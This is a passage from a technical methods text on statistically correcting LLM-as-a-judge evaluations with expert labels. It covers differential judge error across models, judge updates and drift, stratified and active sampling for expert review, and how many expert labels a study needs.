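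If the judge's error rates carry over from A to B, only inversion estimates B correctly. The difference estimator subtracts the six points by which the judge overstates A, even though the judge understates B. Regression calibration does even worse because it assumes that 82% of the answers the judge passes are truly acceptable, as they are for A, when the figure for B is 92%.

If the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 on B's answers, inversion overshoots the true value by almost seven points. The difference estimator is closer, at 0.76, and the raw judge rate is closer still, but in both cases only because two errors partly offset each other.

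Lee and colleagues simulated such a shift by holding the true rate in the test set at 0.5 and varying it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the set with expert labels. At the extremes, according to the formulas, the difference estimator is off by ten percentage points and regression calibration by 16 to 18. The simulations assume that the judge's error rates match in the two sets, as inversion requires, so they cannot show how often this holds for real judges. Lee and colleagues suggest a weaker assumption, that the error rates match among answers of similar length or style. The analyst would then estimate the error rates separately for short and long answers, correct each group and combine the results.

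Fiedler shows that estimating one model's true rate from another model's labels requires dividing by J. Inversion is the regression estimator with λ = 1/J, and if the error rates are the same for both models, no other weight recovers B's true rate from A's labels. Here inversion gives 0.60 + 0.12/0.6 = 0.80. The weight that minimises the variance within one model, 0.64, would add only 0.077 instead of 0.20.

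The specificity cancels from the comparison itself, which becomes

estimated lead = (judge rate for B − judge rate for A) / J.

If the judge's error rates really are the same for both models, sharing 300 expert labels from A gives B's lead a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 2.9 points from separate corrections with 600 labels. The advantage of sharing grows near a tie, because the correction divides the difference between the models by J, and uncertainty about J matters little when that difference is close to zero.

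It also explains the danger. As long as the estimate of J is positive, the corrected lead always has the same sign as the raw one. If the judge ranks the models in the wrong order, the correction makes the error larger. Fiedler's formula for the bias in B's estimated rate is

bias = [θ_B × Δsensitivity − (1 − θ_B) × Δspecificity] / J_A,

where each Δ is the value for B minus the value for A. In the last column of the table, Δsensitivity is 0 and Δspecificity is −0.2, so the bias is 0.2 × 0.2/0.6 = 0.067.

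### A confident result with the wrong sign

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, before trusting such a comparison. In simulations with a true lead of five points, a ΔJ of only 0.05 made intervals from shared inversion too narrow even when J was moderate, and the problem grew as J fell. With J at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, shared inversion had more bias and lower coverage than the raw judge. PPI++, fitted separately to each model, kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

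The study then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions provided the true labels for the corrections, and the rest formed the test set. Shared inversion used labels for Qwen 2.5 only. PPI++ used the same number of labels, divided between the two models, and separate inversion used twice as many.

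The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Shared inversion | Separate inversion | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) |
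| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges ranked it well below Qwen 2.5. Shared inversion roughly doubled or tripled the error in the estimated difference, and its intervals excluded the true difference by a wide margin. The main cause was the judges' lower sensitivity for Gemma 3. Both recognised about 75% of its correct answers, compared with more than 97% of Qwen 2.5's. Separate inversion removed the false precision, but J for Gemma 3 was so low (0.09 and 0.18) that the intervals were too wide to be useful.

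The checks gave a clear warning in biology, where ΔJ was about −0.3 for both judges and its intervals excluded zero. They gave no clear warning in mathematics, where both intervals included zero, yet shared inversion made Qwen 2.5 the winner of what was almost a tie. By Fiedler's formula, the small mismatch in Mistral Large's error rates accounted for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which shared inversion underestimated Gemma 3.

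A small ΔJ is also weak reassurance because sensitivity and specificity can move in opposite directions and leave J unchanged. If the running judge's sensitivity were ten points higher on B and its specificity ten points lower, ΔJ would be zero and inversion would overstate B's rate by 17 points. Similarly, on engineering questions, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma 3 and its sensitivity about 5 points higher, so the interval for ΔJ included zero. Shared inversion estimated Gemma 3's lead at 20.8 points when it was 1.2. Analysts should compare the two error rates separately, as well as J.

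PPI++ identified the right winner in biology but exaggerated its lead. Counting Fiedler's runs with twice as many labels, three of the four biology intervals missed the true lead of 4.8 points. Fiedler links this to poor judge quality, but a low J should not bias PPI++, because the method then relies mostly on the expert labels. An unlucky split of the questions is a likelier cause. The published estimates imply that Gemma 3 led by roughly 12 points on the labelled questions, far more than on the test questions. All four intervals use the same split into 239 labelled and 478 test questions, so the three misses are not independent and are closer to a single miss. In mathematics, law and engineering, all 12 PPI++ intervals contained the true lead.

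The raw comparisons were occasionally right by luck. In law, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by 39 points but estimated the lead at 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. Someone who saw only the comparison could not have known that the scores were so far off.

### Testing a borrowed correction

Fiedler notes that estimating ΔJ takes expert labels from every model, which reduces the saving from sharing. Landesberg and Narayan propose a smaller check. They fit a calibration on one model's answers, have experts label a small sample from each other model, and test whether the calibration's average error is zero for that model. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, the calibration passed for a near-copy of the original model, a more expensive model and one with a different prompt. It failed for the model instructed to be unhelpful, whose quality it overstated by 0.31 on average. Where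 it fails, they recommend recalibrating or not reporting an absolute score for that model.

An error as large as 0.31 is easy to detect, but with the judge in the running example, 50 expert labels give the average error only to within about 11 percentage points either way. The calibration could therefore pass a test and still have a bias larger than most differences between competing models. It is safer to use the 50 labels to correct the estimate than to test the calibration. Adding model B's average error, estimated from those labels, to its calibrated rate gives a difference estimator, which is unbiased even if the calibration fitted to model A is wrong. Its interval shows how much uncertainty remains with only 50 labels.

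Another approach is to include likely sources of differential error in the calibration. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats family bias, a judge's overconfidence in answers from models related to it, as miscalibration within an identifiable group. Its method, based on multicalibration, adjusts the judge's predictions so that they are approximately right on average within many overlapping groups. This reduced this kind of error on preference benchmarks, including for groups that the researchers had not specified. However, family bias does not always favour related models. In Fiedler's biology questions, Gemma 4 was much harsher on correct answers from its predecessor, Gemma 3, than on those from Qwen 2.5.

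If nobody can label the second model's answers, an analyst can report how much the judge's errors would have to differ between the models to overturn the result. In the running example, B's raw lead of 12 points would disappear if the judge overstated B's score by 12 points more than A's.

### Judge updates and drift

The same problem arises when the judge changes between scoring the expert-labelled answers and scoring the pool. Suppose its specificity rises from 0.7 to 0.8 in that time. The new version passes 62% of A's answers. Subtracting the old six-point gap gives 56%, which is four points too low even though the judge has improved.

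Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such changes by having old and new versions of the same judges score a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. The direction of the change differed between judges. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the larger set of proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific assessment of each one, so a reader of its comments might not have noticed the repeated scores.

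The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 matters most for comparisons. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones 0.43 higher, which could have considerably widened the measured difference between a weak model and a strong one. An analyst who checked only the average would have missed this, because the average effect was small and its interval included zero.

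A newer judge is not necessarily more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on three sets of human preference labels. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one release to the next, and no change was statistically significant. The judges' bias could still have changed between releases.

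The expert labels can be reused with a new judge because the answers and the experts' verdicts on them are unchanged. The analyst can run the new judge on the labelled answers and the pool, then recalculate the correction. If rescoring the whole pool is too expensive, the analyst can group the answers by the judge version that scored them and correct each group separately. Zhang and Yang also propose testing a new version on about 48 fixed items, which takes roughly 200 judge calls, to see whether its scores have collapsed, changed order or merely shifted. In their data, a simple rescaling could repair much of the average shift for Qwen but less than 8% of the variation between individual proposals.

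Providers can also update a model without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled items and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. A change in the product being evaluated cannot affect these items, so a change in the gap between judge and human labels must come from the judge. Teams often run an ordinary significance test on such a gap after every new observation, but repeated testing produces false alarms. In Li's experiments, this practice raised an alarm in 75% of the data streams with no change. Li instead uses a sequential test that limits the false-alarm rate however often the team checks the results.

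The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also made the product appear to get worse, the method correctly attributed the apparent decline to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. It did so in all 240 runs on a second data set, which contained summaries.

However, fixed items cannot reveal every kind of drift. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with people because users start asking different questions or the rules of the application change. The judge would still score the old labelled items as before, so they would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires expert labels on new items from the current stream.

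*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which human raters label about 300 new explanations each week to check the judge for drift. Recent additions to the catalogue are sampled more heavily because the developers expect most drift there. During a large online trial, the judge's agreement with the raters stayed within the range expected from the raters' disagreement with each other. That range widens when the raters disagree more, so the check is easier to pass in those weeks. The same labels could also correct each week's average if the analyst weighted them to account for their inclusion probabilities. The analyst would then not need to decide whether drift had occurred.

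### Judging both models on the same prompts

An analyst can make a comparison more precise by giving both models the same prompts and having experts label both answers to each sampled prompt. Let D be B's label minus A's label on one prompt, calculated once from the experts' labels and once from the judge's. The difference estimator of B's lead is then

mean judge D over the pool + mean (expert D − judge D) over the labelled prompts.

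This gives the same estimate as separate corrections on the same data, but its variance is smaller if the two models' results tend to rise and fall together. Some prompts are hard for both models, and some cause judge errors whichever model answers. These shared effects partly cancel within each pair.

Suppose experts label both models' answers to 300 prompts, and the errors left after regression correlate at 0.3 between the two models. The standard error of B's lead falls from 2.9 points to 2.5 with the same 600 expert labels. Labelling A's answers to one set of prompts and B's to another would give little of this benefit, even if the judge had scored both models on every prompt, because most of the uncertainty comes from the expert subsample.

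Fiedler resamples whole prompts in the bootstrap, keeping both models' answers together so that the confidence interval reflects the benefit of pairing. Pairing does not reduce differential error, because a judge that is lenient towards B's style will be lenient on every prompt. The raw comparison is just as biased, with a narrower interval around it, so the analyst still needs expert labels for each model.

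## Choosing which items the experts label

If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, almost all the answers in a simple random subsample will be harmless. The judge has already labelled every answer, and its labels can help the analyst choose the answers for which an expert label would be most useful. The correction can stay unbiased as long as every answer has a known, non-zero inclusion probability π.

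### Weighting by 1/π

An item with a 2% chance of selection has to stand for 50 items in the pool, so the analyst multiplies its gap between expert and judge by 50. The difference estimator becomes

estimate = S̄_N + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the items that experts labelled. As in DSL, dividing by πᵢ cancels the unequal chances of selection on average, so the estimate is unbiased. If every πᵢ equals n/N, this is the ordinary difference estimator. Kim traces this kind of weighting to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. A calibrated prediction of the expert label can replace Sᵢ throughout.

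The choice of probabilities affects only precision. If the analyst draws each item independently, the variance of the estimate around the pool's true rate is

variance = (1/N²) Σ (1/πᵢ − 1) eᵢ²,

where eᵢ is the gap between item i's expert label and its prediction, and the sum now covers the whole pool. An item adds most to the variance when its prediction is badly wrong and its chance of selection is small. Nobody knows eᵢ before the experts have labelled the item, but the analyst may be able to estimate vᵢ, the expected value of its square.

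Let cᵢ be the cost of labelling item i. To minimise Σ vᵢ/πᵢ for a fixed expected cost Σ cᵢπᵢ, the analyst needs vᵢ/πᵢ² to be the same multiple of cᵢ for every item. Otherwise, moving money from one item to another would lower the variance. The best probabilities are therefore

πᵢ ∝ √(vᵢ/cᵢ).

In practice it is often easier to divide the pool into groups, called strata, and label a simple random sample from each. Let W_h be the share of the pool in stratum h, σ_h the standard deviation of expert labels around their predictions there, c_h the cost of a label and n_h the number of labels. The analyst estimates the rate in each stratum and weights it by W_h. For a large pool, the variance is Σ W_h²σ_h²/n_h, and the best allocation is

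n_h ∝ W_h × σ_h / √c_h.

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 work. In the classical version, σ_h is the standard deviation of the expensive measurement within stratum h. With a judge, only the variation the judge cannot predict matters, so labels should go to large strata where the judge predicts the expert's answer poorly and expert labels are cheap.

### A judge that looks for rare failures

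Suppose 1% of a chatbot's outputs are harmful, and a positive label now means "harmful". The judge flags 80% of the harmful outputs (sensitivity 0.8) and clears 95% of the harmless ones (specificity 0.95), so it flags 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.75% of all outputs. The analyst splits the outputs into two strata, flagged and unflagged. All outputs within a stratum have the same prediction, so σ is the standard deviation of the expert labels in that stratum.

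| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pool, W | 0.0575 | 0.9425 |
| Share truly harmful | 0.139 | 0.0021 |
| Standard deviation, σ | 0.346 | 0.046 |
| W × σ | 0.0199 | 0.0434 |
| Best share of labels, equal costs | 31% | 69% |

The next table compares this allocation with some alternatives, again for a large pool.

| Design | Share of labels on flagged outputs | Variance | Labels needed to match 1,000 under the best allocation |
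|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert labels, no judge | 5.75% on average | 0.0099/n | 2,470 |
| Proportional to stratum size | 5.75% | 0.0089/n | 2,220 |
| Neyman | 31% | 0.0040/n | 1,000 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.0046/n | 1,140 |
| Mostly flagged | 80% | 0.0099/n | 2,470 |

The judge explains only about 10% of the variance in the expert labels. With a simple random subsample, the regression estimator would have the same variance as proportional allocation, about 10% below that of the expert labels alone. Also using the judge to choose which outputs the experts label reduces the variance by 60%. A judge can therefore be very useful for choosing what experts should read even if it barely helps to correct an average.

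The exact split matters little near the optimum. Assigning anywhere from 20% to 50% of the labels to flagged outputs keeps the variance within 14% of the minimum. Assigning 80% eliminates the whole advantage, because too few labels remain for the outputs the judge cleared, which make up 94% of the total and include a fifth of the harmful ones. The best share also depends on review time, falling from 31% to 19% if a flagged output takes four times as long to review as a cleared one.

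### When a careful allocation pays

With equal costs, the gain over proportional allocation has a simple form:

n × (proportional variance − Neyman variance) = Σ W_hσ_h² − (Σ W_hσ_h)².

The right-hand side is the variance of σ_h across the items in the pool, so the gain depends on how much predictability varies. In the running example, with a true rate of 0.60, σ is 0.386 among the answers the judge passes and 0.381 among those it rejects, so Neyman allocation would send 66.3% of the labels to passed answers instead of 66% and would save almost nothing.

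Kim works through an intermediate case with 1,000 items in two equal strata. The AI ratings explain 80% of the variance in human ratings in the first stratum and 30% in the second. The study must be as precise as one that uses 200 human ratings and no AI ratings. The best design needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first stratum and 61 from the second. A poor design, with 150 from the first and 45 from the second, needs 195 for the same precision, only five fewer than without AI ratings.

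Comparing 94 with 195 exaggerates the benefit of stratifying, because few analysts would choose the poor design. Uniform sampling would need about 101 by Kim's formula. In the cases Kim studied, stratifying saved at most 12.9% of the human ratings compared with uniform sampling. It saved that much when the AI ratings explained 80% of the variance in one stratum and 10% in the other, but only about 2% when they explained 60% and 30%.

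These savings are much smaller than in the rare-failure example because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata. Even in the 80% and 10% case, one stratum's σ is only about twice the other's, compared with 7.5 times for the rare failures.

Labelling some groups at a higher rate than others can also do harm. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested allocations on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 80.5% of which were correct. They grouped the answers by the model's reported confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. Splitting the labels equally between the groups gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Proportional allocation reduced this to 2.46, and Neyman allocation, calculated from the true standard deviations, to 2.41. Simple random labelling would give about 2.8, so the equal split was considerably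 worse than ignoring confidence. Most answers were in one or two confidence groups, and the equal split put too many labels in the sparse ones.

All three estimates were unbiased even where the model's confidence was wrong, because Choi and colleagues used it only to form the groups.

### Pilots and waves

Neyman allocation needs σ_h, which the analyst can estimate only from expert labels. A common solution is to label a small pilot sample in every stratum, estimate σ_h from it and allocate the remaining labels accordingly.

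Simply pooling the pilot and later labels within a stratum biases its average. If the pilot happens to contain no failures, the stratum gets few further labels and the pilot dominates the average. If the pilot happens to contain several, the stratum gets many more labels, which dilute the pilot's high failure rate. The pooled average is therefore too low when failures are rare.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by letting the pilot items stand only for themselves. If stratum h has N_h items and the pilot finds X_h successes among m_h of them, the estimated rate is

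[X_h + (N_h − m_h) × second-stage average] / N_h.

Given the pilot, the second stage is a random sample of the remaining items, so this estimate is unbiased. But ten pilot labels in a stratum of 90,000 items then have almost no weight in the estimate, so in effect they only help choose the allocation.

A small pilot can also lead to a poor allocation. In the rare-failure example, a pilot of ten unflagged outputs would contain no harmful one about 98% of the time. The estimated σ among unflagged outputs would then be zero, and every remaining label would go to the flagged outputs. Choi and colleagues add half a success and half a failure to each pilot count, which prevents this but overcorrects here, raising the estimated σ among unflagged outputs to 0.21 when the true value is 0.046. If one of ten flagged outputs in the pilot is harmful, the resulting allocation sends 9% of the labels to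 flagged outputs and has a variance of 0.0064/n. That is lower than the variance under proportional allocation, but an analyst who guessed a share between 20% and 50% would get a lower variance still.

Multiwave sampling makes fuller use of the early labels, which both guide later sampling and count toward the final estimate. In *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, Kluger and Bates (2026) start with a uniform random wave, then use all the labels collected so far to set the probabilities for each later wave. An item first drawn in wave 2 was not drawn in wave 1, so its weight is 1/[(1 − π₁)π₂], where π₁ and π₂ are its probabilities in the two waves. Each wave gives its own estimate, and the analyst combines them with shares fixed in advance, for instance in proportion to the planned number of labels.

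Earlier researchers used such designs, for example in the audit of children's health records described above, and checked the intervals by simulation. Kluger and Bates prove that the intervals are valid in large samples even though later selections depend on earlier labels. The proof requires the selection probabilities to be bounded away from 0 and 1 and the selection rule to converge as the pool grows.

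In experiments on house prices, tree cover, protein structure and synthetic data, multiwave sampling did as well as uniform sampling with up to about 1.8 times as many labels, when both used the same kind of correction. The 90% intervals contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Increasing the number of waves from two to six helped modestly in some experiments, and 26 waves brought no visible further gain. A handful of waves is therefore enough, and each extra wave would mean another round of recruiting and briefing experts.

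Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, tested a two-phase review of items that also differ in importance. The aim was to estimate how much of $126.4 billion in private grants to US universities was for research, using 121,070 short descriptions of the grants' purposes. A wrong label on a description covering billions of dollars matters far more than one on a small grant, so the best probability of choosing a description for expert labelling is proportional to its dollars times its expected prediction error.

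With a budget of 100 human labels, including the pilot, the two-phase design had a typical error 42% lower than sampling in proportion to dollars alone, which is equivalent to having almost three times as many labels. But the advantage fell to between 9% and 36% when Koomullil used a single reader's labels, or the majority of three readers, as the standard instead of labels agreed after discussion. It nearly disappeared when the model that predicted the errors was too constrained to fit the pilot labels closely.

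### Active inference

Active inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès in 2024, sets a separate inclusion probability for each item instead of each stratum. A model predicts every label and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The analyst makes the inclusion probabilities proportional to that uncertainty and scales them to add up to n. A weighted coin toss for each item then decides whether experts label it, and the analyst computes the estimate with the weighted difference estimator. The analyst can also retrain the model and update the probabilities as labels arrive.

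For yes-or-no labels, a common uncertainty score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of a positive label. The optimal rule derived above instead uses √(p(1 − p)) when p is accurate. In the rare-failure example, the score is 66 times as high for flagged outputs as for the rest, but the optimal ratio is 7.5. Sampling in proportion to the score would put 80% of the labels on flagged outputs, and that allocation is no better than random labelling without a judge.

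Users of active inference often average these probabilities with uniform ones as a safeguard. An equal mixture would put 43% of the labels on flagged outputs and reduce the variance to 0.0042/n, close to the minimum.

Independent coin tosses also make the number of labels unpredictable. An analyst who expected to label 300 of 10,000 items could easily end up labelling between 267 and 333. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) replaces the independent tosses with conditional Poisson sampling, an older survey method. In principle, the computer adjusts the coins so that each item keeps its intended inclusion probability, then repeats the whole set of tosses until it selects exactly the planned number of items.

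In large samples, fixing the number of labels provably never increases the variance. The benefit is greatest when the predictions are biased, because every extra labelled item then pushes the estimate in the same direction. In tests that estimated mean income in four US states with a model trained on California, the fixed-size method reduced the typical error by up to 4% compared with coin tosses, and by 15% compared with simple random sampling. With a 15% reduction, the method could match the accuracy of simple random sampling using about 28% fewer labels.

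The same experiments show how an overconfident predictor can make targeting harmful. Skalnes and Oberst shifted a model's predictions in a survey about approval of Donald Trump, so that it predicted 65% approval when the true figure was 30%. The shifted model assigned a high probability of approval to many people who did not approve, so those people had little chance of being selected. Whenever one of them was selected, a large prediction error received a large weight. The estimate's typical error was 86% higher than with simple random sampling, equivalent to losing about 70% of the labels.

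The estimate remained unbiased, and a smaller shift increased the error less. When the model overstated approval of Joe Biden by 35%, active sampling's error was still 11% lower than that of simple random sampling. For a very biased predictor, Skalnes and Oberst recommend simple random sampling, or using another model to set the sampling probabilities. A crude model that correctly identifies where errors are common may set these probabilities better than the more accurate model used in the correction.

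### Comparisons and several quantities at once

The best allocation depends on the quantity being estimated. For an overall average, a group with a fifth of the items should get roughly a fifth of the labels if its labels are as hard to predict as the others'. For the difference between two group averages, the variance is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀, where n is the number of expert labels in a group and σ measures how hard they are to predict. If σ is the same in both groups, each should get half the labels, whatever its size.

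*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) automates this choice for many quantities, including odds ratios, regression coefficients and rank correlations. OPAL works out how much each item would contribute to the variance of the estimate, then fits a smooth curve that converts the model's uncertainty score into an inclusion probability. Among the curves that fit the labelling budget, it picks the one with the lowest estimated variance. Because the curve is smooth, one badly wrong uncertainty score cannot give an item an extreme probability.

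In the main test, Ma and Candès estimated how much the odds of an enlarged heart differed between patients under 40 and older ones. They used 19,596 chest X-rays with predictions from an existing model, and only about a fifth of the patients were under 40. With labels for 10–20% of the X-rays, OPAL was as precise as using nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels without predictions. It also beat sampling in proportion to uncertainty. On a smaller breast cancer data set, where the predictor missed many cases in the smaller group, OPAL was still more precise than the same number of randomly chosen labels without predictions, but sampling in proportion to uncertainty was not.

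OPAL optimises one quantity at a time. An evaluation often needs several, such as failure rates in 20 languages. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, treat each survey question as a separate quantity and minimise the total squared error, weighted by importance. Their rule for question q is

n_q ∝ √(w_q A_q / c_q),

where w_q is the question's importance, c_q the cost of a response and A_q the variance left after the regression estimator, σ²(1 − ρ²). To avoid a pilot, they predict A_q for a new question from its wording, using past surveys that had both human and AI answers.

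On two surveys, this reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with spreading the human responses evenly and ignoring the AI. Correcting with the AI's answers but still spreading the human responses evenly reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the benefit came from the allocation. For 26 of the 68 questions in one survey and 40 of the 133 in the other, the best weight λ was zero, meaning that the AI's answers did not help.

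Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, learn A_q during data collection instead. After each label, their method picks the question where another label might reduce the error most for its cost, favouring questions with few labels so far. It needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even spread in simulations, but only up to 4.5% fewer on a real survey of 68 questions. Much of the reason is that the best number of labels grows with the square root of A_q. A_q varied tenfold across those questions, from 0.024 to 0.239, which justifies only about three times as many labels for the hardest question as for the easiest. The gains were larger in constructed cases where importance and cost also varied.

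### Items with little or no chance of review

Many teams send experts only the outputs that a judge flagged, that two judges disagreed on, or that had low confidence. The remaining items then have no chance of being labelled (π = 0), and no weighting of the expert labels can correct for their absence. In the rare-failure example, experts who reviewed every flagged output would find harmful outputs equal to 0.8% of the pool and miss the other 0.2%. Without assumptions about the unflagged outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8% to 95%, by Choi and colleagues' formula for such bounds.

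Agreement between models and high model confidence are poor reasons to exclude an item completely from expert labelling. In Koomullil's grant data, all three language models differed from the human label on 3.8% of the sampled descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. Reviewing only disagreements would miss every case in which the models made the same mistake. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of questions with images, and found all of them overconfident on average. One model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 points.

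Giving some outputs a very small chance of being labelled removes the bias in theory, but in practice it can be nearly as bad as giving them no chance. Suppose 1% of all outputs are harmful, and a team uses 950 of its 1,000 expert labels on flagged outputs and 50 on the rest. Each harmful output the experts find among those 50 adds 1.9 percentage points to the estimated rate. About nine times in ten, they find none, and the estimate is around 0.8%, with a typical 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 0.9%, which excludes the true rate. The estimate is right on average only because it is about 2.7% or more the rest of the time.

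The best allocation puts about 685 labels on unflagged outputs, so each harmful output found among them adds only 0.14 percentage points to the estimated rate of harm. The experts still find no harmful outputs among them in almost a quarter of samples, so the usual confidence interval is unreliable and the analyst needs one designed for zero counts.

A minimum inclusion probability limits how large the weights can get. For example, averaging the targeted probabilities equally with uniform ones keeps every π above half of n/N, so no weight can exceed twice its value under uniform sampling. Koomullil found that Neyman allocation without a minimum gave intervals that missed the true value too often. With an uncalibrated predictor, it was also less accurate than sampling by dollars alone. Adding a minimum improved the intervals and reduced, but did not eliminate, the loss from poor calibration.

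## How many expert labels are needed

To plan a study, an analyst first uses an ordinary sample-size calculation to find how many expert labels the study would need without a judge. Using the judge's labels then reduces that number by an amount that depends on ρ², the share of the variance in expert labels that the judge's labels explain.

### From a target margin to a number of labels

Suppose a team wants a 95% interval of plus or minus m. With expert labels alone, the margin is 1.96 × √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of the expert labels, so the team needs

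n* = 1.96² × σ²/m².

In the running example σ² is 0.24. A margin of three points therefore takes 3.84 × 0.24/0.0009, or about 1,020 expert labels.

With the judge, the regression estimator has a variance of σ²(1 − ρ²)/n + σ²ρ²/N. Kim sets the variance of the corrected estimate equal to σ²/n*, which is what n* expert labels alone would give. The σ² cancels, leaving

1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N,

and solving for n gives

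n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N).

As the pool grows, the denominator approaches 1 and n falls towards n*(1 − ρ²). Adding judge labels cannot take n below this limit, because they do not explain the remaining share of the variance, 1 − ρ², which only expert labels can average out.

In Kim's worked example, a study would need n* = 200 expert labels if it used no judge. The judge rates N = 2,000 items, and ρ² is 0.70. The formula gives 200 × 0.30/(1 − 0.07) = 64.5, so 65 expert labels are enough. At least 60 would be needed however many items the judge rated. If the study had 100 expert labels, the judge would need to rate only about 350 items.

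Extra judge labels help most when the judge is good. Kim compares pools of 200 and 400 items for a study with n* = 100. Doubling the pool lowers the number of expert labels needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1.

For the running example, with a pool of 10,000 and ρ² = 0.385, a three-point margin takes about 660 expert labels with the judge, instead of 1,020 without it. An unlimited pool would reduce the 660 only to about 630. These figures treat the pool as a sample from a larger stream of answers. If the team cares only about the 10,000 answers in the pool, it needs about 930 expert labels without the judge, or 590 with it.

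The table applies the formula to other judges and margins. It keeps the true rate at 0.60 and the pool at 10,000, and rounds to the nearest ten.

| ρ² | ±5 points | ±3 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (experts alone) | 370 | 1,020 | 2,300 | 9,220 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 840 | 1,930 | 9,040 |
| 0.385 (running example) | 230 | 660 | 1,560 | 8,790 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 440 | 1,070 | 8,250 |
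| 0.8 | 80 | 220 | 570 | 7,030 |

Tightening the margin of error increases the number of expert labels needed far more than using a weak judge does. Going from a margin of three points to two multiplies the number of labels by about 2.3, whereas raising ρ² from 0.385 to 0.6, which would be a large improvement in a judge, cuts it by about a third.

At a margin of one point, even an excellent judge saves few expert labels with a pool of 10,000. Experts alone would need 9,220 labels, so the pool is barely large enough even if they label nearly all of it. With a pool of 100,000, the judge in the running example would reduce the expert labels needed to about 5,880. A pool with fewer than n* items can never reach the target for the wider stream.

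*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* gives an example of this limit. Comparing the shares of two types of pancreatic cell would take 785 expert labels without predictions. The best predictor had a ρ² of 0.98, so the floor was about 16 labels. But there were only 500 unlabelled cells, and the plan still required 306 expert labels because the labelled and unlabelled samples together had to exceed 785. In the paper's simulations, the benefit of extra unlabelled items levelled off at about 10 to 20 per labelled item.

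The formula also works in the other direction when the budget fixes n. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends reporting the effective sample size,

n* = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

which is Kim's equation rearranged. For 300 expert labels in the running example, it gives the figure of about 480 reported earlier.

### Estimating ρ² in a pilot

The analyst can rarely know ρ² before the experts have labelled anything. A practical procedure has five steps.

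1. Choose the margin of error, and decide whether it applies to the pool or to the stream behind it.
2. Calculate n*. For yes-or-no labels, σ² cannot exceed 0.25, so that value is safe if the true rate is unknown.
3. Have experts label a random pilot sample from the pool, and calculate ρ² between their labels and the judge's.
4. Put a cautious value of ρ² into the formula and solve for n.
5. Have experts label more random items until there are n in total, then calculate the estimate and its interval from all of them.

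The fourth step requires caution because pilots estimate ρ² poorly. With 100 pilot labels in the running example, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.60, and with 30, anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A team whose pilot gave 0.60 would plan for 440 labels and end up with a margin of 3.7 points instead of 3.

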